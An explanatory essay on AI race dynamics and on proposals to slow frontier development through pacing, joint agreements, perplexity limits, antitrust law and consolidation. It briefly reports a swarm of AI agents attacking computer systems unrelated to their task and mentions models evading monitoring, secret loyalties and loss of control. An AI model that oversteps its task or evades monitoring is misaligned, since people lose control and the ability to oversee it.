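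Building the lead can also increase the risk. Suppose a careful company has a one-in-three chance of being ahead at the right moment, and that its lead would then allow a month's pause. Using the figures above, the plan lowers the risk by about one percentage point on average. But if the company's efforts to get ahead make the takeoff start a month earlier, everyone has a month less for safety research. By the same formula, that would raise the risk from 75 to about 78 per cent. The plan could still be worthwhile if the company is much safer than its rivals in other ways. For a company that already has a lead, though, any harm from building it has already been done, and using the lead for safety is clearly better than using it to race further ahead.

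This may be why people who disagree strongly about Anthropic can agree about the last step. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing. Alexander also prefers a long global pause and treats using up the lead as a backup. They disagree more about how much to prepare for failure and whether preparing for it makes it more likely.

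Amodei rejects part of CA23's description. He denies that the race to the top is about finishing a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. But he also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so a lead over China is still part of the plan. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei thinks a company can raise others' standards from second place, which weakens the case for racing to stay first.

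### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer that intends to hold back may have a safety framework that allows it to stop doing so. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025), examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations (the twelve that METR had counted and Shanghai AI Lab). At least six of the organisations, explicitly or implicitly, judged the risk from their own models partly by comparison with competitors' models.

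| Company | Wording in October 2025 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, and would ask the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | It may "adjust accordingly" if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
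| Google DeepMind | A model isn't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | It may adjust its security level |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a threat | A risk is critical only if the threat wouldn't occur without Meta's model |
| Microsoft | "Marginal capability uplift" over other tools, including open-weight models | Rivals' models may affect its risk assessment |
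| Amazon | "Material 'uplift' in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Rivals' models may affect its risk assessment |

Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025 by saying that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy in the table. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause, partly because of what rivals do, which was only grounds for an exception under the earlier policy. Anthropic's new commitment to match rivals' better safeguards also depends on what competitors do, but it can raise standards.

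The weakest-link problem provides a sensible argument for clauses like these. If criminals can already get a certain kind of help from a rival's model, blocking that help may annoy legitimate customers without stopping any attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that lowering their safeguards in such a case would add little danger.

But before a company can rely on this argument, it has to establish that the rival's model is capable enough to be dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are really weaker, and that relaxing the company's own would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think companies will often lack the information to judge this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had decided whether the model needed them, because testing its own model took so long. It knows much less about its rivals' models, and some of their safeguards may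 not be visible from outside.

The argument also fails for dangers that grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own customers to the same problem. Two models can also be more dangerous together than either alone, if each can do part of a task that the other refuses or can't do. And a rival's weak safeguards don't make it safer for a company to lose control of its own AI.

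More competitors make these exceptions easier to trigger. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two rivals and 65 per cent with ten. One such release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once. Standards could also slip gradually if each company accepts a small increase in risk. Ten successive increases of 5 per cent would raise the risk by 63 per cent.

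OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this. If OpenAI always stays stricter than the developer it is reacting to, its reaction can't lower the industry's minimum standard. A public announcement also gives outsiders a chance to object. But neither condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful of its capable rivals. Williams and colleagues think companies shouldn't treat comparisons of this kind as good practice without much more scrutiny, though they don't reject all of them.

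### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights (the parameters someone would need to steal to copy a model). According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no specific incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

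*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, while its existing models stayed available.

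Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's baseline, a six-week halt to capability research by all three developers at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to about 71 per cent. If only one of them halted and the others didn't react, the risk would be about 74 per cent. Anthropic's delay could lower the risk by less than that because it postponed one training run and not all capability research, or by more because the people who changed teams may keep working on safety after January. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost time, since a run that starts six weeks late can use about 17 per cent more computing power if computing power doubles every six months.

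Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. Even if AI were still six model generations from a dangerous level, the waiting periods would add at most 12 weeks in total, and less if Anthropic used the time for other capability work. The experiment may still help test whether a company can follow such a rule and whether outsiders can check that it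 does.

It is too early to know how much the delay hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But Anthropic's shares, which had started trading only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do serious damage, perhaps because they thought it was too short to matter. One day's price is weak evidence, though, since other news also moves a new stock.

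The rivals' response was mostly verbal. Amodei and Altman had already agreed in September that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman proposed joint limits but did not announce a new delay at OpenAI. The next day, Gangwar asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) whether anyone else would follow. OpenAI's delay in September had followed a security incident, so there is little sign that either company slowed down because the other had.

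## Can many developers agree to slow down together?

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Amodei also preferred a joint pause, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and work out why companies that would all like to slow down might not manage it. The answer matters because a common rule cut the risk from 75 to 6 per cent in Gan's model, far more than one developer could achieve alone.

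### Stopping only if the rival stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Further development might cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes only from the more advanced firm's work, and it disappears once both have stopped.

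Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent but carry a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If its rival has stopped, the firm should stop too, because the gain isn't worth the risk of losing everything. If its rival is still going, the firm would lose customers by stopping and be no safer, because the rival's work would create the same danger. So each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If the month would instead raise profits by 8 per cent, each firm would rather continue regardless of what the other did.

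More formally, let π(x, y) be a firm's rate of profit when its own technology has reached x and its rival's has reached y, and let λ be the rate at which disaster strikes. When both firms are at level t, a firm is willing to stop alongside its rival if

$$\left.\frac{\partial \log \pi(x,t)}{\partial x}\right|_{x=t} \le \lambda(t)$$

The left side is the proportional growth in profit from going slightly further while the rival stands still. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the first point at which this condition holds. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

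A stopping point that suits both firms could still be much too late for everyone else. The firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would, and even a monopolist in this model considers only its own profits.

### Fast detection and trust

Real companies can't see each other's work immediately, so Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm learn of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, a firm that stops first falls behind for months while the danger continues. Neither firm gains by stopping alone, so both may race until disaster happens. If the delay is short enough, both always stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has. Under some further assumptions, their average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

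For example, suppose development carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each month and one firm stops. If its rival takes three months on average to find out, the chance of disaster before then is 13 per cent. If the rival takes a week, the chance is about 1 per cent.

Trust matters as well as speed, because each firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that would both want to stop at once if they trusted each other. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. When it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop almost always do. The chance that they race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival would never stop, so halving those odds cuts that chance to about a quarter.

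At moderate levels of trust, slightly better monitoring can make things worse. When news arrives faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops early. To help, monitoring has to be fast enough that a firm loses very little by stopping first. Trust may also be hard to build, given the incentive Zarkesh described at Anthropic to think badly of competitors.

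### Slowing down without stopping for good

It is unrealistic to expect a company to accept a pause that can never end. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, between zero and a maximum of one. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is below that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level of capability that safety research can handle. The further the firm goes above that level, the greater the danger, which continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

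The firms can race, which means going at full speed forever, or pace. If two firms are level, pacing means that once they reach the limit of what safety research can handle, they advance only as fast as that research does. If one firm is ahead, it may go a chosen distance past that limit and then wait while the other catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capabilities improve and shrink at rate β as its rival's do. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. Starting level with safety research, both firms do better by pacing than by racing if

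$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where λ(eff), the effective hazard, is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as it really is. Suppose that profits grow at 20 per cent a year when both firms race, and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed. Pacing is then better for both if the effective hazard is above 10 per cent a year. A 9 per cent annual rate of disaster would not be enough, which shows how far the firms' interests can be from the public's. (If the firms also cared about harm to other people, they would pace at lower levels of risk.)

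Two firms might each race even when both would do better by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's main result covers firms that respond only to the current state of the race, not to how it got there. The table lists this result alongside the earlier one about trust.

| Level | Effect of danger, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Effect of trust, in *Racing to Ruin* |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The firms race | The firms race until disaster strikes |
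| Medium | They may race or pace | They may stop at once or race until disaster strikes |
| High | They pace | If both are willing to stop, they almost always do |

An agreement could do the most good at medium levels of danger. Neither firm gains by racing if it expects the other to slow down, so credible promises could be enough without fines or inspectors. At low levels, the firms would break such promises, and only an outside rule could make them keep their word. It is hard to tell which level the industry faced in 2026. Its leaders kept racing while calling for a joint slowdown, which is consistent with medium danger, but companies that considered the danger small and wanted to sound responsible would have done the same.

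Faster safety research, greater hazard and more patient firms all make pacing more likely. But racing can persist even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, so funding more research doesn't remove the need to coordinate.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds if new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. Such delays are normal in AI. Anthropic had Mythos-class models about four months before their general release, so a rival that judged it by the models on sale would have responded about four months late.

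### What rivals need to know about each other

The basic race model seems to contradict these results because it deals with a different kind of information. In that model, teams that see each other's capabilities take more risk than teams that know nothing, but they can't respond to how careful their rivals are. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms see what their rivals do and can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

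Competitors can't respond to each other's restraint in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model either. This helps explain why openness about capabilities can do harm in the model when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. A runner-up that learns only that it is behind has a reason to hurry, but it may have a reason to stop if it also learns that the leader has stopped.

An agreement therefore needs good evidence about what developers are doing, such as whether one has started a large training run or how much computing power it gives to research. Precise capability scores are less useful and more likely to provoke a race. But evidence about conduct is hard to separate completely from evidence about capability, because a sudden jump in a developer's scores may be the first sign that it has cheated.

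Evaluators with inside access to a company can help by checking its conduct without publishing its methods. When METR studied Anthropic, it freely shared its main conclusions about risk, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR also kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A rival verifying a joint slowdown this way would have to trust METR but not Anthropic.

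### From two parties to ten

Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for perfect monitoring extends to any number of firms. If only one firm were still going, it would prefer to stop. If two were still going, each would know that if it stopped, the other would too. The same argument extends to three firms, and so on up to the full group. So a large number of firms does not by itself prevent them from all stopping, as long as every firm sees every stop immediately and is confident that all the others will reason the same way.

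With ten developers, it is unlikely that every rival will quickly learn that one has stopped, or that all of them will be willing to stop too. If each rival independently takes three months on average to find out, the last of the nine finds out after about eight and a half months on average. If a developer is 90 per cent confident that each rival is willing to stop, the chance that all are willing is 81 per cent with two rivals but only 39 per cent with nine. To be 90 per cent confident in all nine, it would need to be almost 99 per cent confident in each.

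Ten developers also have more varied beliefs about the danger. In the example with a 3 per cent monthly gain, a developer that puts the risk at 2 per cent will continue even if it is certain that everyone else has stopped. It only has to be more optimistic than the rest, not malicious or selfish, and a larger group is more likely to include a developer that optimistic.

A developer also gains more from refusing to join the agreement when the group is large. Suppose all the developers are equally strong and a developer that keeps going while the others stop is sure to win. With two developers, staying out raises a developer's chance of winning from a half to one. With ten, it raises the chance from a tenth to one.

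A well-designed agreement can reduce some of these problems. If a single trusted body monitors all ten developers, it has ten relationships to manage, while mutual monitoring would need forty-five. The agreement can also be written to take effect only once enough developers have signed, so that nobody has to slow down first. But neither measure helps much with a developer that disagrees about the danger, which is a good reason to prefer a law where a government can impose one.

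### A deal among the leaders

The leading developers could avoid many of these difficulties by making a deal among themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are only three parties, and evaluators already watch them closely. But the developers behind them would keep advancing while they slowed down.

Let G be the followers' lag in months, and let s be the leaders' speed under the deal as a fraction of their normal speed. If the followers continue at full speed, they catch up after

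$$\frac{G}{1-s}$$

months. With a six-month lag, this takes a year if the leaders halve their speed and five years if they slow down by a tenth. In both cases, AI reaches the level at which the followers catch up six months later than it would have done without the deal. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period, but the total delay can't be longer than the followers' lag.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. A deal among the three leaders would provide less than six months, and an American law binding every developer in the country would provide only about six months. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, so in his view even a year or two would be too short.

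The estimate may be too pessimistic, since followers copy some of what the leaders do. If the leaders halved their speed and the followers slowed to 80 per cent of theirs because they had less to copy, catching up would take 20 months and the total delay would be ten months. Stricter chip export controls could have a similar effect, and Amodei supports them partly for this reason. But a deal among the leaders uses up the head start that defenders need.

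A longer slowdown would therefore need China's participation. Amodei's third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments while recognising that their compliance is hard to verify. He welcomed White House steps in September to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline could build some trust, but it falls far short of an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

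### What the 2026 proposals bind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported pacing, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for it, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

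The essay's only commitment was that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by late November.

The second essay, published on 30 November, proposes legislation based on five principles. Mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators would make developers' conduct easier to see. The other two would limit the speed of development. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The government could also block the training or use of models that crossed dangerous thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

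Lifland welcomes the waiting period but doubts it is long enough. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a 60- to 90-day wait that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day trial would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout the takeoff, while its six-week training delay would postpone them by only two or three days. These figures are medians from very wide ranges.

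Governments also sponsored two sets of promises in the autumn. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Reuters reported that the deadline for the safety teams and auditors was the end of the year. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

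Six countries, including France and Canada, joined the ten companies in signing the Paris Call on 9 November. It promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web.

| Attempt | Who has committed to what | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first essay, September | Anthropic, to admit outside evaluators; Altman promised the same for OpenAI | Any limit on speed |
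| White House Accord, September | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, to internal controls and audits | Amazon, Mistral and all Chinese developers; any limit on speed |
| Paris Call, November | Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to testing and incident alerts | Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments; any limit on speed |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November | Nobody yet | A first limit, an inspector and a penalty |
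| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic, to a 14-day wait as an experiment | Every other developer, unless Congress acts |

None of these commitments limits the speed of more than one developer, and the accord covers only five of the eleven leading and near-leading developers. The commitments are still useful because auditors and evaluators could later check whether developers are complying with a joint slowdown, and developers may find it easier to accept inspection first and a limit later.

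*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that pacing is difficult mainly because nobody knows what it means or how to enforce it. Leicht expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress alarms them, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has developed a better one by then.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

A joint limit needs a measure that every developer can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

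Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T to the T words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though this helped competitors. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki explains that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh that concern.

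Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

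Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would react. They could change their training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They might also focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also said in its reply that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

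Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It compares open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading developers, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would apply to them, especially since a limit would push developers to work harder on whatever it didn't cover.

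Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree with much of this criticism but still support the idea. They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct words a probability of zero. An auditor would catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training. They think a limit would work only if a competent third party judged compliance, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

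Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, meaning progress that developers have made but aren't using. Researchers would keep finding better methods during a slowdown, and someone could leak or steal them. A developer that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once and get almost to where it would have been without the slowdown. The temptation to defect would therefore grow the longer the agreement lasted, unless it also limited research into new methods. Nearly every way of slowing AI down has some version of this problem.

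### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down may break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a scheme in which developers all stop work when one of their models shows dangerous capabilities. This could be the most useful form of safety cooperation, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, the kind of conduct the Act was meant to prevent.

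Section 1 applies to agreements, so a developer can slow down by itself without violating it. Anthropic's training delay raises no problem if Anthropic decided on it alone. Pachocki's idea that each developer could adopt the common limits individually may be safer than a signed agreement for the same reason, although a court could still ask whether matching promises amounted to an agreement. Felstead makes a similar distinction about OpenAI's old charter. A promise to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone, but helping a rival would require the rival's consent.

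Companies can probably share safety research, report incidents to each other, test one another's models and write technical standards lawfully if they design these arrangements carefully. Such cooperation doesn't reduce what anyone sells, and it can make products better. Companies would still be wise to keep prices and launch dates out of these discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared attention from regulators. Companies may avoid even cooperation that courts would allow if their lawyers advise against the risk.

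Felstead proposes several safe harbours, or rules that protect conduct if it meets set conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits against its harms to competition. It also limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as they are transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also copy an exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats, which would help with incident reports but not with pauses.

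The government could act faster without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They could issue new ones that cover AI safety. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. Neither step would fully protect developers, because customers and rivals can bring their own lawsuits.

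A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also bind American developers that refused to sign an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in the first essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

### Whether joint limits protect the leaders

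Leading companies have commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself.

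Amodei's own words lend this suspicion some support. In the first essay, he says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading companies could also save a great deal of money if none of them had to outspend the others. But any rule that removes race pressure will benefit the companies under that pressure, so the benefit isn't evidence that the danger is invented.

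The effect on competition depends on the kind of rule. A limit on the most advanced capabilities restricts the leaders first and lets followers catch up. In the earlier calculation, the leaders lose their whole six-month lead. Requiring audits and embedded evaluators is more likely to protect incumbents, because small companies have less revenue to pay for them. New York's law deals with this by exempting developers with lower revenue, but such an exemption becomes risky if a small developer can build a very dangerous model.

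It also matters who writes the rule and who judges compliance. Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf by asking for a law, testing by the government or licensed testers, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. Critics should examine how any resulting rule treats newcomers. A rule that let the current leaders keep selling their strongest models while stopping others from training equally strong ones would protect the leaders, whatever its purpose. If the rule instead stopped everyone at the same level of capability, newcomers could still reach that level and compete on price.

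## Would fewer developers be safer?

Rising costs, mergers and strict rules could all leave the world with fewer AI developers, which some people think would be safer. Others want governments to combine the leading developers into a single project. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines that idea for the United States and its allies in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concludes that one project would probably be worse than several, but stresses that it is very unsure.

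### Three meanings of "fewer"

People who want fewer developers may want fewer companies, a bigger gap between the leader and its closest rival, or fewer organisations able to cause a catastrophe. A single merger can improve some of these measures and worsen others.

Suppose developers A to E score 100, 97, 96, 80 and 78 on a capability test, and any AI that scores above 85 could cause a catastrophe. The table shows the possible effects of three mergers, with invented scores for the merged companies.

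| Change | Companies | Gap between first and second | Able to cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 5 | 3 points | 3 |
| A and B merge and reach 104 | 4 | 8 points | 2 |
| B and C merge and reach 100 | 4 | None | 2 |
| D and E merge and reach 88 | 4 | 3 points | 4 |

Every merger leaves four companies, but only a merger between A and B improves all three measures. If B and C merge, A gains a rival at its own level and has more reason to hurry. If D and E merge, they become dangerous, though neither was before. They might soon have become dangerous without merging, because the cost of matching an older model falls quickly.

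Race pressure depends mostly on the gap between developers, while misuse and accidents depend more on how many organisations have dangerous AI. The number of companies matters most to people who worry about one organisation gaining too much power. Someone who argues for "fewer developers" without saying which of these measures they mean can easily be right about one danger and wrong about another.

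### What consolidation could improve

A single Western project would have no Western competitors. In the basic race model, removing a competitor helps much more when there are few teams than when there are many. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares development by several competing powers to a global game of Russian roulette.

Forethought thinks the safety benefit of having fewer developers might be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project could still race each other. Governments could regulate several companies to reduce racing between them, and competition gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. So the fair comparison may be between one project and several well-regulated ones.

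Pooling American developers' chips in a single project could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. A longer lead might let the US slow down later. Suppose the lead is six months and pooling brings American AGI forward by four. The lead grows to ten months if China doesn't react. But if China combines its own developers and gains five months, the lead shrinks to five, and both countries reach AGI sooner. The project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause at the crucial time.

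With fewer developers, thieves would have fewer places to steal a model from. If three developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their model weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 per cent. Merging them into a single project would make theft less likely only if that project's own risk stayed below 27 per cent. The project would have more money for security and closer help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it were very large, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Forethought expects consolidation to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

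Better security also wouldn't prevent distillation, which needs only customer access. A single project could prevent it by refusing to sell access to its best models, but then nobody else could use them.

Oversight would probably be simpler with fewer developers. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic alone, so studying ten companies the same way would take far more people or time. But if the government ran the only project, it would be inspecting itself.

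### What several developers protect

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would control more resources than any one company, and no rival would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, because customers couldn't go elsewhere. The government would work closely with any AGI developer, but its attention is limited, so it would probably become more entangled with one project than with five.

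In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. It could, for example, train AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve everyone but actually serve the group. This would be harder to detect with fewer independent experts. Forethought acknowledges that a project could have checks and balances, or let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. But these protections would be policies, which the project could abandon more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

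Power could also become concentrated without a conspiracy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it ultimately obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could end up running something close to a world government. A private company is less likely to gain that much power, because its government can watch it and take it over. If one did, its chief executive might become a dictator. The note gives this as one reason to prefer a project led by several democratic governments.

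Having several developers prevents this only if they stay close together. If one is far ahead at the crucial time, the others can't restrain it, however many there are. A lead that would let a careful developer slow down would also let an ambitious one dominate. This is probably the hardest problem in the debate, because a change that reduces one danger tends to increase the other. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It also suggests making the leader sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best (which counts better methods as well as more chips). Either rule would help spread power but also keep the race close.

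Several developers may also make different mistakes. This helps if one developer's staff can find a flaw that another's missed, but not if any single mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe. And more companies don't guarantee more variety, because developers with a common goal are more likely to share flaws. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) observes that AI research mostly aims at a single, maximally powerful model, and that benchmarks test models one at a time.

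Staff and customers can also leave a developer they distrust, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A researcher who objected to the only project would have to leave frontier development. However, customers can also switch developers to avoid ethical conditions. When Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its AI in February 2026, OpenAI signed a deal to fill the gap, and some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). The government would have found it harder to get around a refusal by a sole private developer, although a sole developer run by the government would have had little chance to refuse.

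Finally, outsiders can learn a lot by comparing developers. FAR.AI's test of safeguards was informative partly because two developers' safeguards held and two didn't. A company whose safeguards failed can't easily claim that nobody could have done better. If there were only one project, outsiders would have nothing similar to compare it with.

### How the conclusion depends on the assumptions

Forethought's preference for several projects depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single project would cut that risk by a quarter but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control is 8 per cent, the project removes two points of risk and adds three, so it does net harm. If the risk is 40 per cent, it removes ten points and adds three, so it does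 much more good than harm. Forethought's authors put the risk from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks it is much higher could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer a single project.

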